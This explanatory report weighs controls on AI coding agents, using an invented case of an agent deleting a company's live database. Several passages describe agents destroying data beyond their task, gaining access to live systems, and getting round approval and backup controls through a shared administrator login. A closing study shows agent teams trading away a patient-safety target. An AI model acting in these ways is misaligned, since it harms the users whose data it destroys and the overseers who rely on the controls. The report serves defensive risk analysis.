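The backup has a better chance of working on most rows. The harm is easy to notice when clinics call about it, and in the reports where Zhong and colleagues could tell, 83% of users noticed the harm at once. Recovery is less certain. Of the cases with a known outcome, 31% were easy to repair, 29% took substantial effort and 40% could not be fully repaired. These shares probably overstate the danger, because people are more likely to post about a disaster than about a file they recovered in a minute. The same work also supports the separate credentials, because programmers often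 rely on the version history kept by a tool called Git, which stores it in an ordinary folder that an agent can delete along with everything else.

### How often people catch a dangerous command

The main uncertainty about the approval control is how the person would respond. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reports that users accept 93% of permission prompts. Its later article, *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), reports that users accept 97% of permission prompts but reject 39% of the agent's plans. Anthropic takes this as a sign that many people approve commands by reflex, though it grants that most of the commands are probably safe.

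An acceptance rate does not measure how many errors people miss. Suppose that 30 of 1,000 prompts are for dangerous commands, and an engineer refuses 30 prompts. The acceptance rate is 97% whether the engineer refused all of the dangerous commands or none of them. The comparison with plans does not help much, because a user may reject a safe plan to get a different design.

Medicine has the same difficulty. *Using shared clinical decision support to reduce adverse drug events*, a review of hospital alert systems, reports that clinicians override between 49% and 96% of warnings about drug interactions, and concludes that such rates effectively cancel the safety benefit. But it also describes a medical centre where 92% of alerts were judged on review to be clinically insignificant. Clinicians there could have overridden nine in ten alerts without harming anybody, but we can't tell from the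 override rate alone whether the alerts they overrode were the insignificant ones.

Counting missed errors requires knowing which commands were dangerous. Anthropic hired 1,053 testers for a coding study and replaced one permission prompt in each session with one for a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers, or 13.6%, refused it. The refusal rate fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more prompts. The testers were working in a test environment with none of their own data at stake, so they may have taken less care than an engineer working on a live database. However, they knew they were being evaluated, which should have made them more careful. Anthropic also had a product to promote, an automated checker that blocked 89% of the same commands.

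People did much better in other experiments. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026), 113 people from outside the software industry supervised an agent through a simulated day of 18 actions, seven of which went beyond the task. Participants who had to approve every action blocked 59.6% of those seven, although 12 of 34 let the agent permanently delete an old work timesheet. scalex.dev's *Humans missed 1 in 3 threats approving AI agent commands* describes a browser game in which players approve or deny commands against the clock. Across 409,000 decisions, players missed a third of all threats but only 11.7% of the obviously destructive ones.

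Much of the gap between 13.6% and 88.3% probably comes from what people expected. The game warned its players, and about a third of the commands they saw were threats, whereas an engineer at the appointment company might see one dangerous request in a year. Anthropic's 13.6% is therefore the closer guide, though the company would ask for approval only on destructive commands, and fewer prompts should mean less fatigue. Refusing a command requires both noticing the danger and acting on it, so these rates cover two of the five questions. With the other three left at 90%, the approval control works about 10% of the time at the testers' rate and 64% at the players' rate. The managed case should give that whole range until the company has its own evidence, which it could collect by planting a fake deletion request every month or so and counting the refusals.

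The wording of the prompt also affects what people approve. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026), a survey of agent permission systems, finds that most approval prompts in real products show a raw command on a single line. Hossain and colleagues tested whether more information helps by having 80 volunteers judge 960 requests, half of them unsafe. People approved 55% of the unsafe requests when they saw a short description of the action, but 24.2% when the screen restated the user's original restriction and spelled out what the action would do. A plain log with the same facts in time order brought the figure down to 32.5%, so most of the improvement came from having the facts. The further gain from arranging them around the consequence could be due to chance.

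In the example, a prompt that shows only the name that confused the agent is likely to confuse the engineer as well, and the engineer may still feel quite sure. In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) had 36 people complete programming tasks with an agent that sometimes introduced faults. Participants readily spotted faults that caused a visible failure, but they often missed silent ones while remaining highly confident. If the engineer catches the mistake in the managed case, the description should include what on the screen reveals it, such as a line stating that clinics are using this database now.

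### What the controls cost and what else they change

The unmanaged case has no approval step, so the managed case must include all the time spent on approvals. Suppose the agent issues 1,000 legitimate destructive commands a year, mostly to clear out test data. In the experiment by Hossain and colleagues, the median decision with the fuller screen took 33.2 seconds, and people approved 85.8% of legitimate requests. At those rates, the company's engineers would spend about nine hours a year reading prompts and wrongly refuse 142 commands. The number of refusals is probably too high, because people become suspicious when they know that half the requests are unsafe. Even so, players of the approval game blocked a routine command for clearing old build files 45% of the time.

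Nine hours is not much, but waiting for approval may add a substantial delay. An agent that asks for approval at 11 at night stops until morning. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) gives an illustrative sample of 10,000 actions by OpenAI's coding agent, of which 720 would have interrupted somebody under manual approval. The amount of review can also vary widely between systems that seem similar. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026), a study of errors in long agent tasks, cites two systems whose unaided accuracy differed by 0.3 percentage points. To reach 76% reliability, people had to review 39.2% of the cases for one and 29.6% for the other.

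Controls create problems of their own. A second backup account is another place from which the clinics' client records can leak. If only two people hold its credentials and both are away, nobody can use the backup that day. A hurried restoration can also overwrite good data with old data. In *AI Loss of Control Incident Management*, Gruetzemacher (2026) expects that shutting down networks or power to contain an AI system, a control on a far larger scale, would itself do severe damage.

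People also change their behaviour once a control is in place, and managed cases most often leave this effect out. Anthropic found that 25% of interactive sessions start with permission prompts switched off, and that 62% of users have at some point bypassed them or told the tool not to ask again about shell commands. Automatic approval contributed to the problem in 80 of the 290 reports that Zhong and colleagues studied. One user had disabled delete protection so that an agent could clear duplicate files, and the agent later deleted 90% of the project. *Let the Agent Do It?* warns against reading repeated approval as trust, since it may reflect habit, fatigue or pressure to deliver. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) argue in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* that long use of automation also weakens the skills and attention that a reviewer needs. The author should therefore describe the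 approval step as it will be after a year of use, when it may no longer be in place.

Asking people for approval less often can lead them to block fewer of the actions they should stop. Yan let one group set standing rules in advance, choosing "allow", "ask" or "never" for each kind of action. These rule-setters saw about 11 prompts each, while people who decided on each action individually saw 18. But the rule-setters blocked only 40% of the actions that went beyond the task, compared with 59.6% for the other group. The rule-setters had chosen "ask" for 114 of 140 rules, and when the agent did ask, they approved two-thirds of the actions they should have stopped.

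The managed case has at least three possible endings. In one, the engineer refuses the command at 10.40 and spends the rest of the morning finding out how the agent got a token for the live system. In another, the engineer approves it, and the company loses the database and restores Tuesday night's copy by late evening. In the worst, the engineer approves it and the new backup also fails, which leaves the company with Sunday's copy and the same week of rebuilding as in the case without controls. Even the best ending leaves some risk, because the agent can try again until somebody deletes the token.

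### Scenario scrutiny

Checking the links one by one does not ensure that the story makes sense as a whole. *Scenario Scrutiny for AI Policy* (2025) offers a test for that. In it, the AI Futures Project, the research group behind the AI 2027 narrative, asks anyone with a policy for advanced AI to write a plausible story in which the policy makes the world better, and to keep asking what happens next. The group believes that many proposals fail this test, and it lists six weaknesses that the test can expose. Its examples concern artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do intellectual work about as well as people can, but the weaknesses also occur in small proposals.

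Some proposals have little content. The AI Futures Project calls these "applause lights" and gives the example of someone who calls for democratic, multinational development of AGI without having thought about what that would involve. "Meaningful human oversight" in a board paper is often just as empty until the writer has to specify who will watch which screen and when. Other proposals rest on a bad analogy. Retraining helped workers through earlier waves of automation, but a general AI could also do the jobs they retrained for. Similarly, a manager who signs three invoices a day is a poor model for an engineer who approves a hundred commands.

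A third weakness is setting a goal without working out what happens after it is reached. Many strategies aim to beat China in a race to AGI, and the AI Futures Project quotes the writer Gwern asking what the winner would then do with a lead of perhaps a year. In the running example, the author also needs to describe what happens after "the engineer refuses", since the agent may look for another route. A related weakness is making optimistic assumptions, especially that people will ignore their own incentives. Countries that sign an AI safety agreement will probably look for ways out of it, and an engineer with a deadline has an incentive to click "approve". The AI Futures Project suggests asking whether the world is "in equilibrium", meaning that every actor has already done whatever best serves its interests. One reader objected that some political leaders act on ego or whim. The AI Futures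 Project accepts that actors don't always serve their own interests, but it wants the author to explain why when they don't.

Writing the story can also reveal inconsistencies. While drafting a scenario, the AI Futures Project wanted the United States and China to agree to a pause, then realised that much of the technology for verifying one did not exist. It added a crash programme to develop that technology, and this changed its policy priorities. Finally, a proposal may not address the important problem. In AI 2027, a leading company must either continue with a system that may be misaligned (pursuing goals its makers did not intend) or hand the lead to a Chinese rival. A law making AI companies liable for harm has little effect on that choice.

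Supporters of such a law could fairly answer that it was meant to help only at the margin. For modest proposals, the AI Futures Project offers a further test in a footnote. The author first writes out the future they expect, then adds the proposal. If nothing changes, the author looks for a version in which the proposal does matter and asks how likely that version is, and how far they had to "contort the mainline scenario into a pretzel" to reach it. This is a good test for controls because it catches authors who have changed the incident to suit the remedy without saying so. The backup passes easily because the story needs only a copy that restores. Approval requires more assumptions, since the rule has to cover requests to the hosting provider, the prompt has to identify the live database, and the engineer has to read it carefully. An approval rule that covered only file deletion would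 matter only in a different incident.

The AI Futures Project acknowledges four drawbacks of writing scenarios. Readers can get stuck on details, because a story doesn't show which parts its author is sure of or which ones the argument depends on. A story takes longer to read than a list of principles, which matters to a busy official. Writers can become more confident just because they have been concrete, while still being confused about the parts they glossed over. They can also become attached to one future, when even their best guess may be unlikely. The project suggests adding notes and supplements, including a short summary, using outside reviewers, and writing several scenarios with different starting points. A company might apply the last suggestion by rewriting the incident with a different agent, a different hour, or a leak instead of a deletion, and seeing which controls still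 help.

Passing the test is a minimum requirement. The AI Futures Project compares it to a bid for a building contract. The client should insist on a blueprint, a cost breakdown and structural calculations, but a firm does not deserve the contract just for supplying them. Similarly, a plausible story does not show how often the incident would happen or whether a simpler control would work as well. The backup proposal passes the test, for example, but an engineer could stop the incident at its second step by taking five minutes to delete the old token.

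## Calculating the difference the controls make

Working out whether the two controls are worth their cost takes only simple arithmetic, but the answer depends heavily on the figures used. Every frequency, cost and failure rate below for the appointment company is invented, except where a study is cited.

### The formulas

The calculation uses expected loss (incidents per year × average cost) and avoided loss (expected loss in the unmanaged case − expected loss in the managed case), and adds a third measure:

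benefit-cost ratio = avoided loss per year ÷ cost of the controls per year

A ratio above 1 means that, on average, the controls save more than they cost. The cost has to include staff time and delays as well as the purchase price. *When Agent Automation Becomes Profitable* (Xu, Dai and colleagues, 2026) applies the same test to single actions by an AI agent, where intervening is worthwhile if the expected loss avoided at least equals the added cost.

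"Incidents per year" must mean the same thing in both cases. Here it means the number of times a year the agent sends a command that would delete the live database if nothing stopped it. Approval blocks some of those commands but does not change how often the agent sends them.

The frequency is also an average count, not a probability. A rate of 0.5 a year means one attempt every two years on average, and if attempts occur independently, about 39% of years will contain at least one. *Qualifying and Quantifying Risk Under the EU AI Act* (2026) notes that the same harm can look improbable when counted per interaction and probable when counted per year. If the company's agent carries out 20,000 tasks a year (another invented figure), 0.5 attempts a year is one in every 40,000 tasks. A board may well react differently to "one in 40,000" and "every other year", so the author should give both.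 The yearly figure also rises with use, which is why *Underwriting the Agent Economy* recommends that insurers base premiums partly on how much a customer uses AI.

### A first calculation

Suppose that the agent tries to delete the database an average of 0.5 times a year. Losing the data permanently costs the company $2m, and restoring them from a backup costs $50,000. Wednesday's incident in the story falls between these outcomes, because Sunday's backup lacked the latest records, but we use only two outcomes to keep the arithmetic short. With no precautions, every attempt costs $2m, so the expected loss is 0.5 × $2m = $1m a year.

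We now add the two controls and assume that approval and the new backups each fail 10% of the time. An event tree starts from one event and splits at each control into a branch where the control works and a branch where it fails. The probability of each outcome is the product of the probabilities along its path. The first large-scale use of event trees was the Reactor Safety Study, which the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission published in 1975, according to *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026). That study also used fault trees, which work backwards from a failure to the combinations of causes that could produce it. Analysts often use a fault tree to calculate the failure rate at each fork of an event tree. The five questions about each control in the previous section amount to a small fault tree, since the control fails if any answer is no.

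The event tree for this calculation has three ends. Approval stops 90% of attempts, and these cost nothing. The backup restores the data after another 9%, at $50,000 each. In the remaining 1%, both controls fail and the company loses $2m. The average cost of an attempt is therefore

0.09 × $50,000 + 0.01 × $2,000,000 = $24,500,

and at 0.5 attempts a year the expected loss is $12,250. The avoided loss is $987,750. If the controls cost $250,000 a year, they return 3.95 times their cost, and the company should expect to lose its data for good only once in 200 years.

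### A second calculation

The first calculation compares the controls with a company that has no precautions, which is the limiting version of the unmanaged case and not the baseline. Suppose instead that the existing backups restore the data half the time. An attempt then costs 0.5 × $2m + 0.5 × $50,000 = $1,025,000 on average, and the baseline is $512,500 a year. (Charging $50,000 for every restoration slightly undervalues the new backups, whose copies are more recent.)

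The new controls should also be less reliable. Suppose that approval fails 40% of the time and the new backups 20%. In 10% of incidents, moreover, a shared cause disables both controls and nothing can restore the data. The event tree now has four ends:

| What happens (invented figures) | Chance per attempt | Cost | Contribution to average cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| A shared cause disables both controls | 10% | $2,000,000 | $200,000 |
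| Approval stops the deletion | 0.9 × 0.6 = 54% | $0 | $0 |
| Approval fails, the new backup works | 0.9 × 0.4 × 0.8 = 28.8% | $50,000 | $14,400 |
| Approval and the new backup fail separately | 0.9 × 0.4 × 0.2 = 7.2% | $2,000,000 | $144,000 |
| Total | 100% | | $358,400 |

At 0.5 attempts a year, the managed loss is $179,200. The avoided loss is $512,500 − $179,200 = $333,300, and the ratio is 1.33. The controls still save more than they cost, but the net yearly gain has fallen from $737,750 to $83,300. The company should now expect a permanent loss about once in 12 years.

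Avoided loss dropped by $654,450 between the two calculations, and about three-quarters of that drop ($487,500) comes from including the existing backups in the baseline. Using realistic failure rates but keeping the $1m baseline would still have given a ratio of 3.28.

### Shared causes

The shared cause affects one incident in ten but produces more than half of the managed loss. Eliminating it would raise the ratio to 1.70, while making approval perfect in all the other incidents would raise the ratio only to 1.65.

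Both controls could fail together if, for example, an engineer fixing an urgent fault logs in on the agent's machine with an account that has administrator rights over both the approval settings and the backup store. While that login lasts, the agent can get round both controls. Multiplying the two failure rates would miss this, because it treats the failures as independent. The author should therefore look for anything the controls have in common, such as an account, a supplier, a machine or a tired employee, and give it its own branch at the start of the tree.

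Shared causes matter even more to an insurer. An insurer with many customers can normally rely on good and bad luck to balance out, but Xu and colleagues show that this fails when all customers face a common fault, such as a bad update to a model they all use. Suppose the average customer loses $10,000 in a normal year, but each year there is a 1% chance of a common fault that costs every customer $1m. The average loss per customer is then $19,900 a year. The standard deviation of that average, which measures how much it varies from year to year, never falls below about $98,500, however many customers the insurer adds. The danger is realistic, since *Underwriting the Agent Economy* reports that over 80% of deployments depend on three model providers. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) warns that insurers' methods suit risks with an obvious financial cost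 but can miss those that arise when several risks interact.

### Break-even points and sensitivity tests

A sensitivity test changes one assumption at a time and recalculates the result. The most important one here is the frequency. At 0.2 attempts a year instead of 0.5, the avoided loss is $133,320 and the ratio is 0.53, so the recommendation reverses. The break-even frequency is the one at which the avoided loss equals the cost of the controls. Each attempt costs $1,025,000 without the controls and $358,400 with them, a difference of $666,600, so

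break-even frequency = $250,000 ÷ $666,600 ≈ 0.375 a year,

or one attempt every 32 months. The board no longer has to decide whether 0.5 is the right figure. It only has to judge whether the agent would try to delete the database more or less often than that.

The rate of attempts is still hard to judge. If the true rate is 0.5 a year, the company has a 37% chance of seeing no attempts in two years, and if it is 0.2, the chance is 67%. Two years without an attempt would be unsurprising at either rate. A log of blocked commands would help the company estimate the rate.

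The other assumptions have break-even points too:

| Assumption (invented figures) | Value used | Values tried | Resulting ratio | Break-even |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attempts per year | 0.5 | 0.2 and 1 | 0.53 and 2.67 | 0.375 |
| Existing backups work | 50% | 80% and 20% | 0.16 and 2.50 | 59% |
| Cost of permanent loss | $2m | $1m and $4m | 0.68 and 2.65 | $1.49m |
| Shared cause disables both controls | 10% | 30% and 0% | 0.60 and 1.70 | 19% |
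| New backups fail | 20% | 50% and 10% | 0.91 and 1.47 | 44% |
| Approval fails | 40% | 90% and 10% | 0.94 and 1.57 | 82% |

The result is most sensitive to how often the existing backups work. Changing the frequency of incidents by 10% changes the ratio by 10%, but the same relative change in the backups' success rate changes it by nearly 15%. If the backups work 59% of the time instead of 50%, the new controls are no longer worth their cost. The success rate is also one of the easiest figures to check, because an engineer can try restoring several old copies and count how many work. The company should do that before debating the approval step any further, because the recommendation would stay the same even if that step failed twice as often as assumed.

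The approval step could still change it in the worst case. Anthropic's testers refused few dangerous commands. With the other assumptions in the previous section, their results imply that approval would fail about 90% of the time and the ratio would be 0.94. The better results from players of the approval game imply a failure rate of 36% and a ratio of 1.36.

### Ranges instead of single figures

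Changing one figure at a time can hide what happens when several are wrong together. Suppose the frequency could be 0.2, 0.5 or 1, approval could fail 36% or 90% of the time, and all six combinations are equally likely. The ratios are then 0.37, 0.55, 0.94, 1.36, 1.87 and 2.73. Their average is 1.30, close to the original answer, but a board that saw only the average would not know that the controls lose money in half of the combinations.

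When more of the figures are uncertain, there are too many combinations to list, so analysts use Monte Carlo simulation. A computer draws a value for each input from its range, calculates the result, and repeats this thousands of times. The spread of results shows how often the ratio is below 1. The simulation adds no information about the inputs, so if somebody guessed the ranges, the spread is a guess too, though it does show what the guesses imply together.

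*Applications of Risk Science to AI Fairness Evaluation* (2026) recommends ranges for single probabilities as well, such as "between 25% and 50%" instead of 40%. It also advises telling decision-makers how strong the knowledge behind an estimate is, because the same range can rest on very different evidence. For example, the company might base an estimate that 10% to 30% of its backups fail on 40 test restorations or on a short conversation.

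A cautious author can use the high end of a range, which *Qualifying and Quantifying Risk Under the EU AI Act* describes as a way to overestimate risk deliberately when the evidence is uncertain. This is reasonable for deciding whether a system is safe enough to use, but it is misleading in a benefit-cost ratio if the author uses the high end only for the unmanaged case.

### When rare losses are enormous

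Although the expected loss is $179,200 a year, most years cost nothing and about one in 12 includes a loss of $2m. If the company has only $1m in reserve, a single incident could bankrupt it, which the average doesn't show. The author should therefore also report the chance of a loss too large to survive. In the second calculation, the controls reduce the chance of losing $2m or more in a year from 22% to 8%. A company might sensibly pay for that even at a ratio below 1, just as people buy insurance that costs more than they expect to claim.

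Averages are even less reliable when the worst losses are far larger than the rest. Suppose a failure costing $40m happens once in 200 years on average. It adds $200,000 a year to the expected loss, more than all the incidents in the managed case combined. If the controls prevented half of these failures, the ratio would rise from 1.33 to 1.73, and if they prevented none, it would stay the same. Yet there is a 95% chance that ten years of perfect records would contain no such failure, so much of the case for the controls could depend on an event that nobody at the company has seen.

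AI incidents may be becoming less frequent relative to use, while the worst ones become more severe. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* compares an index of incidents with an index of AI use and finds that incidents per unit of use fell by about 80% from 2023 to 2025, though it describes the data as noisy. Over roughly the same period, the most serious cases went from invented refund policies to lawsuits over deaths. If both trends continue, rare events could account for most of the expected loss.

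Xu and colleagues deal with this by adding a second charge to the insurance premium, based on the average of the worst 5% of outcomes. On 1,000 real records of coding agents at work, controls that responded to what the agent was doing reduced that average by 72%. Insurers have no systematic history of claims against AI agents, so Xu and colleagues used written rules to assign hypothetical losses.

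### How AI risk modelling joins scenarios to estimates

Researchers who study larger AI risks also have to turn scenarios into numerical estimates. In *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management*, Touzet, Papadatos and colleagues (2025) argue that risk analysis needs both. Analysts who lack a scenario tend to measure whatever is easy to measure, such as a model's test scores, and decision-makers need estimates to weigh one scenario against another.

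Murray, Barrett and colleagues (2025), in *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling*, set out a six-step method for estimating AI risk. They choose representative scenarios, break each into steps, and estimate the risk when attackers make little or no use of AI. They then choose measurable indicators of AI capability, estimate how AI at each level of capability would change each step, and combine the results. They calculate risk by multiplying the frequency of attempts by the chance that every step succeeds and by the resulting harm. This is also a with-and-without comparison, but of AI rather than a control, and adding AI usually increases the loss.

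*An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (2025) comes closer to a paired scenario. It estimates the risk if a developer doesn't release an AI assistant, releases it without safeguards, or releases it with safeguards. Its final output is the risk added by releasing the assistant with safeguards, compared with not releasing it. The value of the safeguards would be the difference in risk between releasing the assistant without them and with them. These two differences are easy to confuse, and a developer could truthfully report that its safeguards greatly reduced risk even though the release increased the overall risk.

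Murray and colleagues take the starting estimates for such models from historical rates, case studies and incident reports, and ask a specialist to review them. To test whether this review works, they secretly falsified three of the 12 probabilities they sent to one cybersecurity expert, who objected to all three. This result is encouraging, but it comes from a single expert. To estimate the effect of AI, they use benchmarks (standard sets of test tasks) and ask experts how an AI system that can solve a given task would affect each step of an attack. The experts give a best guess, a lowest and highest plausible value, and their confidence in that range. They then discuss their answers and estimate again.

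*Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Murray, Quarks and colleagues, 2025) applied the method to nine kinds of cyberattack. Nine of the 43 human experts approached made the estimates for one kind, ransomware attacks on small and medium-sized businesses. Repeating this work was too slow and expensive, so a language model playing five different experts estimated AI's effect on the other eight.

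On the scenario that both groups estimated, the simulated experts' probabilities were within 6% of the human experts' on average. The groups disagreed much more about quantities such as the number of attackers and the damage per attack, for which the simulated experts' estimates were up to 70% lower. Multiplying the estimates together compounded these differences, so the two results for how much AI increases the total risk could differ by more than a factor of ten. Rare, very large losses also skewed the human experts' results so much that the average was higher than three quarters of the outcomes.

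Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues (2025), of the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, plot the severity and persistence of 12 scenarios in which people lose control of AI systems, using economic damage as a guide. They do not estimate how likely the scenarios are, and they warn that the boundaries between their categories are not exact. Their analysis can distinguish a nuisance from a catastrophe, but it can't be used to calculate a benefit-cost ratio.

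### False precision

Jackson and colleagues based their paper on a workshop of 22 experts, many of whom doubted that more detailed models were worth building with the current data. A detailed model needs more inputs, and if many of them are guesses, the model may give a "false sense of accuracy" even though small changes in its assumptions can produce very different answers. Several people who build these models, including Murray, co-wrote the paper, so the paper is partly self-criticism.

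One of their objections is that most current models assume, with little justification, that their inputs are independent. An AI system that is good at writing malicious software, for example, is probably also good at hiding it. Five inputs form 10 pairs that could be related, and 10 inputs form 45. The second calculation for the appointment company has eight inputs, counting the cost of the controls, and therefore 28 pairs. It allows for a connection between only two of the inputs, the failures of approval and the new backups.

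A second objection is that nobody can check the results against real events. Insurers can compare a flood model with records of floods, but the AI catastrophes in these models have not happened. Analysts can still test whether a model's results are stable when its inputs change, but stable results may be wrong, for instance if every version leaves out the same scenario. Because any model covers only some of the ways things can go wrong, Jackson and colleagues suggest reading many current estimates as lower limits.

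Touzet and colleagues favour quantification but warn that people give too much weight to numbers, especially precise ones. For example, the appointment company's managed loss of $179,200 is exact enough for a reader to check the arithmetic, but it comes from failure rates rounded to the nearest 10%. A fairer summary for the board would be "roughly $200,000, and possibly several times that". The simulated insurance portfolio used by Xu and colleagues raises the same problem. Their method reduced the average pricing error from $17,700 to $569, but they generated the losses from their own rules, so the smaller figure does not show how close the prices would come to real claims.

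The best argument for using numbers is that they make disagreements specific. Two engineers who both call a risk "significant" may not notice that one means once a year and the other once a decade. Murray and colleagues give this reason for publishing their cyberattack estimates, but they advise against basing decisions on the exact figures and consider the results more useful for setting priorities. Jackson and colleagues agree that models can produce very different loss estimates and still rank the remedies in the same order.

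Controls can sometimes be ranked even when the frequency of attempts is uncertain. In the running example, suppose that $50,000 of the $250,000 pays for the new backups, and $200,000 pays mainly for engineers on call at night to answer approval requests. The backups alone would avoid $214,500 in losses a year, or 4.29 times their cost. Adding approval would avoid another $118,800, or 0.59 times its cost. At 0.2 attempts a year, both ratios fall by 60%, but the backups still avoid losses of 1.72 times their cost. The company can therefore buy the backups without settling how often its agent will try to delete the database, even though the two controls together fail the test at the lower frequency.

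## Testing the comparison in exercises and simulations

Most of the failure rates in the appointment company's calculation were guesses. The company can replace some of them with evidence by testing the incident in exercises and simulations. Staff can talk it through in a tabletop exercise, or carry out part of the response in a drill. To learn how AI agents behave, the company can give them the same task many times in a test environment, with a control switched on in half the runs. Each method provides different evidence. A tabletop exercise may reveal that nobody knows who holds the password for the backup account, but it can't show how often restoring from the backup works.

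### How a tabletop exercise works

In a tabletop exercise, people discuss how they would respond to an invented incident as it unfolds. *Research and Practice of Delivering Tabletop Exercises* (Vykopal, Čeleda and colleagues, 2024) describes the usual format. Each participant takes a role, such as chief security officer. The organisers hand out "injects", which are prewritten messages, such as emails or news articles, that give new information and call for a decision. They send more than the participants can comfortably handle, to imitate the stress of an emergency. Afterwards, everybody reviews the decisions. An exercise lasts from a few hours to a few days and needs little more than pen and paper.

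The appointment company could hold an exercise in an afternoon. In the first message, three clinics complain that they cannot see their bookings. From later messages, the group learns that the live database and its nightly backups are gone. After each message, the group has to decide who stops the agent, what to tell the clinics and which copy to restore. To choose a copy, the group also has to ask who can open the new backup account that day.

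AI companies hold similar discussions in private. Curi (2026) reports in *AI companies plot "day after" scenarios for public revolt* that executives at Anthropic, OpenAI and other companies are discussing what would follow a catastrophic AI event, most likely a cyberattack, and that their planning focuses mainly on educating members of Congress. OpenAI confirmed that it runs preparedness exercises, while Anthropic declined to comment. Governments and research organisations have published more about their exercises.

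### The CISA and RAND exercises

In June 2024, the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) held the federal government's first tabletop exercise with private companies on AI security incidents. According to CISA, more than 50 experts met for four hours at a Microsoft building in Virginia. They came from companies such as OpenAI, Nvidia and Amazon Web Services, and from agencies including the FBI and the National Security Agency. They worked through how they would share information and coordinate a response to a cybersecurity incident involving an AI system. Participants told Axios that such an attack would need a different playbook from an ordinary hack (*Microsoft, OpenAI, Nvidia join feds for first AI attack simulation*, 2024).

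CISA planned to write that playbook, and it tested a draft in a second exercise with AI companies and operators of critical infrastructure. CISA's *Joint Cyber Defense Collaborative (JCDC) Artificial Intelligence Cyber Tabletop Exercise Series* lists the aims of both exercises, such as finding weaknesses in response plans, but gives no measure of how well the participants did. A better response in the second exercise than in the first, which had no playbook, would not have shown that the playbook helped, because the second also brought in infrastructure operators and anybody who attended both had already practised once.

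RAND has published much more detail in *Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025). The researchers ran one two-hour scenario four times with different people, who played senior members of the US National Security Council. Of the 50 participants, 17 were current or former government officials, and the rest were mostly policy analysts. Nine of the 12 people in the third group were junior analysts, while all 11 in the fourth were current or former officials.

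The scenario begins with a cyberattack on vehicles, robots, drones and infrastructure that has killed 26 people in Los Angeles. Nobody knows who is responsible. The participants discuss what to recommend to the president, then move forward a week and learn that AI agents outside anybody's control carried out the attack and are spreading through computer systems worldwide.

All four groups found that their response depended on who was behind the attack. If China was responsible, they would treat the attack as an act of war and prepare for a move against Taiwan. If an AI agent was acting alone, they would need China's help to lock down networks, and it would be hard to do both. They therefore wanted a faster way to trace attacks, along with steps that would be useful regardless of who was responsible, such as isolating data centres that might be compromised. They also doubted that the government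 could shut down vulnerable machines on a large scale.

Repeating the exercise revealed more problems. Only one group pointed out that the AI agents would probably have compromised the telephone and internet systems needed to coordinate a response. An organiser who ran only one of the four sessions would have had a three in four chance of missing this.

*Insights from table-top exercises in Europe on AI safety and cyber misuse* (Shamir, van Soest and colleagues, 2026) describes a similar exercise with 15 to 20 senior officials in each of Germany, the Netherlands and France. In the scenario, criminals use a fictional government-backed AI model for cyberattacks. In the second half, a rival model appears that is just as capable, has few safeguards and can be downloaded by anyone for free, so the officials can no longer limit the harm by putting pressure on one developer. The officials had no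 agreed threshold for a national crisis, so they spent time debating whether they were in one. They also had no independent way to check what the developer told them about its model.

Participants may report gaps that don't exist. *Responding to the Unknown* (Institute for Security and Technology, 2025) describes a crisis simulation in Washington after which one attendee concluded that there was "no plan, no manual" for any of the situations. An attendee can know only that they have never seen a plan, so organisers should check such claims against the records afterwards.

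### Why these exercises rarely measure a control

The organisers of an exercise decide what happens in it. If they tell the appointment company's staff that the new backup restored perfectly, the exercise continues as if that were true. Vykopal and colleagues found that most of the exercises in the research they reviewed follow a fixed sequence of events. In such an exercise, even an excellent decision may not prevent the next disaster, because the organisers have already scripted it.

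Smith and colleagues suggest giving future groups better-protected infrastructure, or the ability to trace the attack quickly, to see how much these would help. That would be a paired scenario with people playing both versions. It could usefully show whether officials make different decisions when they know who the attacker is, but not whether investigators could trace a real attack in time, because the organisers would supply the answer. Smith and colleagues also made small changes to their scenario between runs, which does no harm in a search for gaps but would weaken a comparison.

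An exercise can still test how people choose. *Algorithmic Stability*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies, reports crisis simulations in which the level of AI capability had no observable effect on the players' strategy. Such a result deserves less weight if only a few groups played, because a modest effect could easily go undetected.

Participants' own opinions are a poor substitute for measurement. *Disaster Preparedness Training for Emergency Medicine Residents Using a Tabletop Exercise* describes an exercise with 18 trainee doctors. Their confidence rose from 2 to 4 on a five-point scale, and all 13 who answered the later survey called the exercise an effective way to teach. Their scores on a test of medical knowledge rose only from 63% to 64%, which could easily be due to chance. With so few answers, the survey could have missed a modest improvement, but knowledge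 clearly did not rise as much as confidence. Organisers rarely check even this much. Only three of the 14 papers that Vykopal and colleagues reviewed in detail dealt with assessing the people in the exercise.

Drills are easier to measure than tabletop exercises. The emergency-planning publication DomPrep notes that observers of a drill can record whether people complete a task within a set time, whereas participants in a tabletop exercise only talk about what they would do. A timed test restoration is a drill, and ten of them would improve the estimate of the new backup's failure rate in the appointment company's calculation more than any number of discussions.

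### Simulating a team of AI agents

Researchers can run an incident hundreds of times if they replace the people in it with AI agents. Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues (2026) did this in *Aligning AI Teams* to find out why a team of agents can act less safely than a single agent running the same model. In one task, the agents built a program to decide which intensive-care patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. They had 400 artificial patient records to learn from, and the researchers tested the finished program on another 100, including 28 sepsis cases.

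The agents were instructed to catch at least 95% of cases and to keep the average cost to $1,000 per patient. Treatment cost $4,000 and discharge $500, so catching 27 of the 28 cases would cost at least $1,445 per patient, even without any false alarms. The agents therefore had to give up one goal. The safety score was the share of cases they caught.

The ordinary team had a project manager and eight programmers, each responsible for one part of the program. The researchers ran most arrangements about 30 times on each of five Claude models from Anthropic. With Mythos Preview, the most capable of the five, the team's safety score was 59 percentage points below the single agent's. The gap was 36 points for Opus 4.7 and 35 for Opus 4.6, but about 5 for Opus 4.1 and 1 for Sonnet 4.6.

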